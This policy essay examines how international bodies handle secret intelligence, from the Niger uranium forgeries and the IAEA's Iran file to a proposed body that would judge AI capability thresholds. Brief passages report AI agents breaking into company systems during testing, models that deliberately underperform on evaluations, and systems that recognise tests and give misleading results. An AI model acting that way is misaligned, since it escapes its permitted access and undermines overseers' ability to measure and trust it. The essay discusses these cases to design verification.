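Inspectors often cannot tell whether the reports share an origin. If they think the two possibilities are equally likely, they can average the two sets of counts. That gives 72 true cases (midway between 80 and 64) and 108 false ones (midway between 180 and 36), so the probability is 72 in 180, or 40%. Reports agree more often when they share an origin, so the agreement should raise the inspectors' estimate of a shared origin from 50% to 72%. This is why the probability is below the midpoint between 31% and 64%.

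### When the provider chooses what to send

These calculations assume that Norland passes on everything its sources say. Suppose instead that it has four independent sources, two who say there is a workshop and two who say there is not, and it forwards only the two reports that say there is. The inspectors would calculate a 64% probability of a workshop. With all four reports, they would be back at 10%, because each denial cancels one accusation.

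Inspectors who suspect this can allow for it, but the report loses most of its value. Suppose Norland has five independent sources and forwards one incriminating report whenever it has any. If the workshop exists, at least one source will almost certainly report it. If it does not exist, at least one of the five will wrongly report it 67% of the time, or in about 605 of the 900 false cases. The probability that the workshop exists is then roughly 100 in 705, or 14%. With ten sources it falls to 11%, barely above the inspectors' initial estimate. They should therefore ask how many sources Norland consulted and what the others said, although they may have no way to check the answer.

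Nobody knows error rates like these for a real intelligence service. Using them also assumes that mistakes are accidental, but someone may have fabricated the evidence, as happened with Iraq.

### The Niger documents

Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, several governments seemed to have evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* traces the reports that reached Washington to forged documents offered for sale by a former Italian spy, Rocco Martino. Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA issued three reports on the supposed deal, all based on information from the same foreign service. A US intelligence official told the newspaper it was "a classic case of circular reporting", in which one piece of information arrives by several routes and so appears to have been confirmed.

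Some analysts were impressed that the text of the alleged contract fitted earlier intelligence about an Iraqi ambassador's trip to Niger in February 1999. The trip was real, but a forger who knew about it could have made up a story to fit it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, was then inspecting Iraq. Jacques Baute, who led its work there, asked the US government for details in January 2003. A CIA chronology released with the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal* shows that American officials briefed his office on 4 and 5 February. They said "two streams of reporting" pointed to an attempted purchase, but they could not confirm the reports.

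They also gave Baute copies of the documents in the original language. In its instructions, the CIA said only that the information could go to the inspectors, and officials took this as permission to hand over the papers themselves. This mattered a great deal because, according to the chronology, the originals contained errors of format and grammar that did not survive translation. A summary would also have hidden these errors.

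Baute told the Los Angeles Times that he became suspicious after a Google search. A letter supposedly written by Niger's president in 2000 cited the constitution of 1965, but a newspaper article showed that Niger had adopted a new one in 1999. His team then compared the papers' form, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. It also questioned both governments, which denied the deal. On 7 March, in a speech published as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". The agency had taken about a month to reach that conclusion. The US embassy in Rome had received the papers the previous October, and State Department analysts had warned the CIA in January that they might be forgeries.

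France had seemed to be a separate source. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that his government believed Iraq had tried to buy the uranium. According to the CIA chronology, American diplomats reported on 4 March that Baute had said the French based their first assessment on the same documents. Alain Chouet, a former French intelligence officer, told the Los Angeles Times that his service had rejected Martino's papers as fakes in 2002. If so, the diplomats had apparently not been told.

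The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the IAEA's finding within days, but Britain did not withdraw its own claim. Britain had told the inspectors that it could not share its intelligence because another government had supplied it, so they could never test it. In 2004, an official British review led by Lord Butler concluded that Britain had intelligence from "several different sources" about the purpose of the 1999 visit (excerpts in the Los Angeles Times, 2004). The review also concluded that the claim did not rest on the forgeries (PBS, 2004). But Martino said that Italy's intelligence service had sent his dossier to Britain. Italy denied this. Outsiders could not tell whether the British sources were independent of the forgeries. After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad since 1991.

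### The file on Iran

The IAEA's work on Iran took much longer, and the evidence was better. In 2005 the agency learned of what it called the "alleged studies documentation", a collection from one member state. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes letters, reports, videos and engineering drawings amounting to more than a thousand pages. They appeared to show that Iran had worked on uranium processing, high explosives and fitting a new payload into a missile.

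Agency staff met the state's representatives several times to ask about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten other states sent information, including financial records and details of suspects' travel. The agency also did its own research. A member state said that a foreign weapons expert had helped Iran with explosives, and the agency confirmed in three separate ways, including an interview with him, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. This did not establish what he was doing there, and Iran said he had been helping to make tiny industrial diamonds.

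Between February and May 2008 the agency showed Iran electronic versions of some documents in the collection. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that called them forged, though it accepted that some of the names of people, places and organisations were right. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) records Iran's complaint that it could not prove forgery without copies. ElBaradei (2008), in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, said that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and that the providers had not authorised him to pass on copies. He thought that releasing the less sensitive documents would help his investigation. In another *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, he asked the providers to let him share them.

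Iran's complaint had some merit. The agency criticised Iran for concentrating on form and format, but defects of that kind had exposed the Niger forgeries. Iran's conduct was harder to defend. The agency reasonably invited it to mark which parts of the documents were true and which were invented, produce original letters and contracts that it admitted existed, and let inspectors meet people named in the file. Iran could have done all of this without copies, but according to the agency, it stopped engaging on the substance after August 2008.

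In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency judged its information to be "overall, credible", because it came from many independent sources that agreed on people, dates and technical details. The agency said Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear explosive device under an organised programme until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might still be going on. It did not name the states that supplied the material, so readers could not check whether their reports were independent.

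Inspectors gained more access in 2015, as Iran and six other governments settled a wider nuclear deal. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) goes through 12 areas of suspected work, and the results varied:

- **Workshops.** The documents described three workshops where engineers had made missile parts. Inspectors visited two and found that their features and equipment matched the description. Iran provided a video of the outside of the third, which had closed.
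- **Parchin.** States had reported a large steel chamber for explosive tests at this military site. Inspectors asked for access in February 2012 and got it in September 2015. By then satellite images had shown Iran demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. The chamber was not there, but samples did not support Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals for explosives.
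- **Missing uranium.** In 2011 the agency had measured 19.8 kg less material at a laboratory than Iran had declared. It later decided that the amount of natural uranium involved was within the margin of error.
- **Preparations for a nuclear test, and the warhead's firing system.** The agency had received nothing new on either since 2011. It repeated what the documents indicated and gave no verdict of its own.

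The agency also downgraded an earlier indication about a device for starting the chain reaction. It concluded, more narrowly than in 2011, that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and some separate activities afterwards, including computer modelling of a nuclear device. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* quotes the agency's view that none of this had gone beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and acquiring some technical skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reports the resolution with which the agency's governing board closed the file that December.

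The assessment's careful wording was one of its strengths. The report states when inspectors had checked something, and uses the phrase "information indicated" when they had only a state's documents. A court giving a single verdict of guilty or not guilty cannot show how confident it is in each finding.

### What each body may do

| Body | Use of information the accused has not seen | Standard of proof |
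|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) | Prosecutors could follow it as a lead. They needed the provider's consent, and had to disclose it, before using it in evidence. | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| International Criminal Court | The same. Judges may also read withheld material to decide whether the trial can be fair. | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Special Tribunal for Lebanon | Prosecutors could follow it as a lead. An anonymous statement could not be the sole or decisive basis for a conviction. | Beyond reasonable doubt |
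| International Court of Justice | It has no established procedure for reading one side's secrets alone. It can ask for a document and note a refusal. | "Fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges |
| UN panels of experts | They may rely on confidential sources in public reports. | Varies; the Yemen panel gives two conflicting standards |
| UN Ombudsperson | She may base a recommendation on it. | A "reasonable and credible basis" |
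| EU courts, after *Kadi* | Judges may rely on it, but must consider how far the person's inability to answer weakens it. | Evidence for at least one of the stated reasons |
| IAEA, on Iran | It based assessments partly on documents of which Iran had no copies. | None stated; "overall, credible" in 2011 |

Bodies that can imprison people generally require disclosure before they use information as evidence. Bodies that rely on undisclosed material mostly make recommendations, write reports or review preventive measures, although an EU judgment upholding an asset freeze is binding.

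### Should secret information ever ground a binding finding?

A strict rule would bar the use of secret information as evidence. The Niger case supports such a rule, since inspectors exposed the forgery partly by using Niger's own letters and the two accused governments' accounts. A judge who had seen only an American summary would have had little reason to doubt it. The rule is also less restrictive than it seems, because investigators can still use the secret information as a lead. For example, once inspectors had visited the Iranian workshops, they could report what they saw there.

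But the physical evidence a lead points to can disappear before inspectors reach it. The agency waited more than three and a half years to enter the building at Parchin, and said that Iran's activities there had "seriously undermined" its ability to conduct verification there. If secret information can never count as evidence, a state benefits from delaying inspectors until the physical evidence is gone. An inspectorate can partly offset this by making a finding about the obstruction, which at Parchin was visible in commercial satellite images. However, obstruction is a different and usually lesser breach than building a weapon.

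The alternative is to allow secret information that an independent person has read. In the example of the 1,000 claims, suppose a reader examines Norland's first report, always accepts a true one and catches half of the false ones. That leaves 80 true cases and 90 false ones, raising the probability that a claim is true from 31% to 47%. She would have to catch three-quarters of the false reports to raise it as much as a second independent source would. The work of Baute's team shows that a good reader can catch a forgery, but the team had the original papers and could question the accused. Like the Ombudsperson, a reader may have only what the provider chose to show her, and she may not learn that two reports had the same origin.

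A reader's approval is therefore enough for a reversible measure, such as freezing assets while a review continues. A finding of guilt or an irreversible penalty also requires that the accused first learn at least the substance of the claim and have a chance to answer it.

The Lebanon tribunal's limit on anonymous statements suggests a compromise, in which secret information may support a finding but not decide it. But a secret report can decide a case even when most of the evidence is public. Suppose three independent public sources make a claim 88% likely, the body requires 95%, and a secret report of the same quality raises the probability to 97%. To respect the limit, judges would have to ask whether they would have reached the same finding without the report. They could use it only if the answer was yes, so it could never change their finding.

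## What a body judging AI capability could take from these rules

As of December 2026, no international body has the power to decide whether an AI system has passed an agreed capability threshold. If governments created one, it could borrow most of its rules on secret information from the courts and panels. Unlike a court, which cannot repeat the events it is judging, the new body could test a model again if its inspectors had access to it. A secret report would therefore be most useful for getting inspectors to the right model quickly.

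### What exists and what is only proposed

The UN has had a scientific panel on AI since August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members analyse "existing research" on non-military AI and publish an annual report that does not recommend policy. They may consult outside experts informally. The terms give them no right to inspect a model and no procedure for receiving confidential information from a state. The United Nations' *FAQ* adds that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards, and that its findings do not need UN approval.

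In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the institutions needed for independent capability assessments "embryonic". It wrote that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also warned that governments may not have the evidence for a decision until it is too late to make it.

For now, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI depends on what companies disclose. Its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examines an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and wider research. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific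 Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the panel's July report warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, but took much of its evidence on capability from developers.

National AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models themselves. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union linked their institutes through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China was not a founding member. The network's founding mission covers research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development, but not intelligence from states. The network has no authority to rule that a developer has passed a threshold.

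Other proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and prohibit some research. Verification is key to the plan because the members would not trust one another. The two leading members would probably use their intelligence services to watch each other, so the coalition would need to agree on terms for receiving accusations before the first one arrived.

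Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The United States has objected even to the UN panel, which has no powers. The Inquirer quotes an American official, Lovelace, as saying, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence.

### Secret findings about encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the new encryption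 standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

The public learned of this in pieces. On 30 November Anthropic published a different result, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of those new standards. Two days later three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. It was unclear whether the warning concerned Anthropic's published result. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat while cryptocurrencies plunged. The companies' statement of 5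 December clarified that the two sets of findings were unrelated.

Outside cryptographers examined the lattice result and judged the attack impractical, but only a small circle can examine the restricted findings. A government outside that circle has only the word of two companies and the agencies they told. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so it is unclear whether their claims corroborate each other. Both are bringing forward the costly replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, which is some evidence for the findings.

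A body judging AI capability could not solve the problem of confidential evidence by demanding publication, because the best proof that a model can break a cipher is a working method for breaking it, which attackers could also use.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models.

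The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the agencies' detailed allegations about which models each company used, when, and how it disguised its requests. The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". None of the six companies replied to requests for comment.

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the allegations had no factual or legal basis. It also said that distillation was normal, that American companies distilled Chinese models too, and that Washington was using state power to suppress competition. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry took the same two positions earlier in the year, when American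 officials accused Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model. Both can be true, but the argument that distillation is normal and Washington is suppressing competition does not help determine whether these companies did what the agencies described.

The American companies' records of who sent which requests could help settle much of the dispute. An independent analyst could search them again, as defence experts could search the Lebanese phone records. But the American companies have commercial reasons to keep the records private, and they compete with the companies they would be helping to accuse. Three agencies do not count as three sources if they all relied on the same records.

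A capability body would measure what a model could do, however the developer had built it, so it would not need to decide who copied whom. But it would receive many accusations like this one from governments whose own companies would gain if a rival had to stop.

### Norland accuses a company in Belmark

Suppose Norland and another imaginary state, Belmark, have joined a treaty that requires developers to stop training any model that can complete a month-long AI research project without human help. A capability body decides when a model has reached that threshold.

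Norland's spies copy a file from a company in Belmark. It records that the company's newest model, which is not on sale, completed nine out of ten such projects. Norland passes the file to the body in confidence.

The body could start from the ICTY's Rule 70, which let a provider keep control of its information. It should avoid the bulk intake of documents that judges could not read, which halted the Lubanga trial. It could therefore accept the file on these terms:

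- Norland submits each document separately and explains why it needs to be secret.
- The body may follow up the information at once, without revealing where it came from.
- Norland cannot stop the body's independent reader, or anyone reviewing the decision, from seeing the file. The body keeps a copy until the case closes.
- A senior Norland official signs a statement of whether Norland or an ally obtained the information, how many sources Norland consulted and what the others reported.
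- The body needs Norland's consent to quote the file or show it to Belmark, and Norland must answer a request within five days.
- Norland agrees in advance that the body may tell Belmark, in its own words, about anything in the file that weakens the accusation.

The signed statement is modelled on the minister's affidavit in the ICTY's 1997 suggestions for secret documents.

Rule 70 fits this case badly in one respect. Governments usually gave the ICTY their own secrets, whereas Norland's file belongs to the company Norland spied on. Showing the company the file would reveal that Norland had been inside its network, but would not teach it anything dangerous, because it already knows the contents. Publishing the file could teach others something dangerous if it explains how to train such a model. Norland's consent should therefore not be enough for publication, and the body would need its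 own power to keep dangerous material secret.

### Using the file only as a lead

The body can now look for evidence that does not depend on Norland. It can buy satellite images of the company's data centres, ask for records of chip sales and electricity use, and test the models the company sells. It can also ask other members what they know and how they learned it.

Suppose the body first put the chance that the company had passed the threshold at 10%, and Norland's report raised this to 31%, as in the earlier example of the weapons workshop. The body then finds that the company ran its largest data centre at full power for four months. If it thinks a run that long is three times as likely when a company has passed the threshold as when it has not, the probability rises to 57%.

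Leads are less useful to a body judging AI capability than they were to war crimes prosecutors. Norland's recording of the general led prosecutors to two drivers who had heard his order, but an electricity record shows only that a company trained a large model, not what the model can do. Testing the models on sale may not help much, because companies can have stronger ones they haven't released. The researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the weaknesses in encryption. The body can learn only a limited amount about what a model can do without access to the model itself.

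### Asking Belmark for access

The body could adapt the ICTY's rules on orders to states for its request. It would describe the model as precisely as it could, explain why the model mattered, and ask for no more than it needed. Belmark would have to make the company preserve the model and its records, and admit testers within ten days. Unlike the ICTY, this body would have only the powers that Belmark had accepted in the treaty.

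The body would also tell Belmark the substance of the accusation, which is that one of the company's models can complete month-long research projects alone. It would not have to mention Norland or the file.

Inspectors could then set the model ten new projects of similar difficulty. They might use shorter tasks first, since waiting a month for an answer could be dangerous. If the model succeeded, the body would no longer need Norland's file, genuine or not. A second team could repeat the tests.

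A failed test would prove much less. The company might have supplied a weaker version, or the inspectors might not have known how to get its best performance. The model might also have deliberately performed below its ability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that leading systems are becoming better at recognising tests and producing misleading results. Inspectors would therefore also need the company's own test records and interviews with its engineers.

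A body judging AI capability would have to work quickly. The atomic agency waited 43 months to enter the building at Parchin in Iran. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double six to ten times in 43 months, so by the time inspectors got in, the systems could complete tasks at least 64 times as long.

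### If Belmark refuses

Belmark might say that testers would steal the company's secrets. Article 72 of the Rome Statute requires a state with such an objection to look for a compromise with the court. The body could offer testers from countries that Belmark trusts and let them work only on the company's premises. They would take away only the scores, and the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) would stay in the building.

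If Belmark still refused, the body could make a finding of non-cooperation, separate from any finding about the model. It could also draw an adverse inference, which the International Court of Justice avoided when Serbia withheld its defence records.

How much the refusal proves depends on how often an innocent state would refuse. If Belmark would refuse 90% of the time when its company had passed the threshold and 60% when it had not, refusal raises the probability that the company passed it from 57% to only 67%. If the testing terms were reasonable enough that an innocent state would refuse only 15% of the time, the probability would rise to 89%. The body can therefore learn more from a refusal if it makes its tests less intrusive.

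A refusal to allow a model to be tested is more urgent than a refusal to hand over old minutes. The Serbian records stayed the same while the judges argued about them, but a company could keep training its model during a dispute. The body should also record whether the company or its government refused, because an innocent company might welcome a test that its government forbids.

Belmark might instead deny the accusation without evidence. A general denial like the Chinese ministry's should change the estimate very little. The body should give more weight to an answer it can check, such as records showing that the company spent those four months training a weather model.

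### What the independent reader adds

The body's independent reader would examine Norland's file from the day it arrived, as the UN sanctions Ombudsperson does with confidential material, but she would also ask how Norland obtained it and whether other members' reports came from the same source. If she could catch half of all false reports and Norland's passed her review, the probability that it was true would rise from 67% to 80%.

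Unlike the Ombudsperson, she could also test a secret claim. If the file records that the model redesigned a computer chip in three days, she could have inspectors give the model a similar problem among many others, without telling Belmark why.

Finding a suitable reader would be much harder. A log of test results is easy to forge, and only someone who has run such tests is likely to notice that the scores are too neat or the timings impossible. Many people with that experience work for the leading developers or for the governments making the accusations, so the body would probably need a small team with no recent ties to either side. Norland could object to a member for a stated reason, but it should not choose the team from a list it had approved, which providers could do at the Lebanon tribunal.

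### Grades of finding

In its 2015 assessment of Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency separated what its inspectors had checked from what states' documents indicated. A body judging AI capability could make the same distinction by using a few fixed grades for its evidence.

| Finding | What the body needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | A confidential report that nobody has checked | Follow it as a lead and order the developer to preserve the model |
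| Credible | The independent reader's approval | Order a pause of up to 30 days for testing |
| Probable | Support from a source independent of the provider, a probability above the treaty's standard, and a chance for the accused state to answer the substance | Order a temporary halt and review it every 60 days |
| Measured | Its own tests, which a second team has repeated | Impose the treaty's full halt |
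| Tested and not found | Adequate access and no sign of the capability | Lift any restrictions and close the case unless new information arrives |

Belmark's company would be graded "probable" if Belmark had learned the substance of the claim and still refused testing. Norland's file would have helped justify a temporary halt, but the body could not impose a full halt without measuring the model.

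These grades require less evidence than a criminal court would, because a halt sends nobody to prison and the company can resume training from a saved copy of the model. But the company may lose customers and fall behind its rivals, and lifting the halt would not undo that. The body should therefore have to justify each extension with new work, so that a temporary halt does not become permanent for lack of review.

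The body would also need protection from vetoes. A finding could take effect after five days unless every member voted to reject it. The Ombudsperson's recommendations work similarly, but take 60 days. Belmark or an ally could not then block a finding alone. However, any one of Norland's allies could stop the others from rejecting a bad finding, so the accused state would need a quick appeal to people who had not made the original decision.

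### How probable is enough?

The "probable" grade needs a number, and the right one depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the model has passed the threshold, *W* the cost of a wrongful halt and *M* the cost of missing a real one. If the body orders a halt, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it does nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *M*. A halt is the cheaper choice when

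*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If wrongly halting the company for a year would cost $30 billion and missing a dangerous model would cost $90 billion, the body should act when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 30 / (30 + 90), or 25%. A standard of 95%, which is one way to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", would make sense only if a wrongful halt cost 19 times as much as missing a dangerous model.

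The formula assumes that a halt would prevent all the harm and that a justified halt costs nothing. If a halt would prevent only half the harm, the body should count only $45 billion in prevented harm, and the standard would rise to 40%.

Almost everyone would dispute the inputs. The company would say a year's delay could destroy it. If it put the cost of a wrongful halt at $300 billion, the standard would be 77%. Belmark might add the cost to its whole economy and accuse Norland of trying to cripple a competitor. Someone who thought crossing the threshold was harmless would put the cost of missing a crossing near zero and would never order a halt.

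Scher and colleagues write that many experts think premature superintelligence could cause human extinction. No sum of money captures that loss, but even valuing a missed threshold at $9 trillion would lower the standard to about a third of 1%. The body's initial estimate of 10% would then justify halting the company before Norland had reported anything. People who accept those figures have little reason to judge companies one at a time, so it makes sense that they propose a general halt.

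On the original figures, Norland's report alone gives a probability of 31%, which would be enough to justify a halt. But if Norland had five sources and forwarded only the incriminating report, the probability would be about 14%, which is too low. A government could therefore stop a foreign competitor by choosing which reports to send, so the "probable" grade also requires evidence from elsewhere, whatever the formula gives.

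Members should agree on the standard when they write the treaty, before they know whose company it will be used against. Otherwise, Norland would argue for a low standard in this case and a high one the next time its own company was accused.

A short pause is easier to justify. If a month's pause does a twelfth as much harm as a year's halt and gives inspectors time to find out the truth, the standard of proof falls to about 3%. The body's estimate was already higher than that before any report arrived, so on these figures it should routinely test every model of this size.

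### Would states stop sharing?

Norland might refuse these terms and withhold the file, as the United States withheld its intercepts from the ICTY. AI intelligence could be even harder to share, because the source might be an engineer whom the company could identify from a single document. Norland might also worry that another member would pass the file's technical details to its own developers.

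However, Norland came to the body because it wanted the company halted, and Carnegie and Carson's study suggests that governments are more willing to share when they have such a political interest. If the body will not order a pause until a reader has seen the file, Norland has a reason to let her see it. The UN gave way under similar pressure in the Lubanga case.

This incentive works only for accusations. Norland has little to gain from sharing a report that clears Belmark, and even less from reporting its own companies. In the encryption case, the US government said publicly that there was a problem but not what the companies had found. The treaty would therefore have to require members to report their own developers' results, with penalties for concealing them.

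The body could also accept tips on easier terms. Norland could describe the file without handing it over or saying how it obtained the file, and the body could use the description as a lead but never to support a finding. The body would lose little by that limit, since a report that nobody may check should hardly change the body's estimate.

Over time the body could also learn which governments to believe, since inspectors would test many of the models that governments had reported. After 20 tests of models reported by Norland, the body would have a rough idea of how often Norland was right. Norland would then have a reason not to exaggerate, because a false alarm would make its next report less credible.

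The objection remains strong when a report is true, urgent and too sensitive for Norland to show to anyone. If the body found no other evidence, it could not order even a 30-day pause, and the company might pass the threshold while inspectors were still asking for access. Routine tests would catch some of these cases, but not a model the company had hidden from inspectors.
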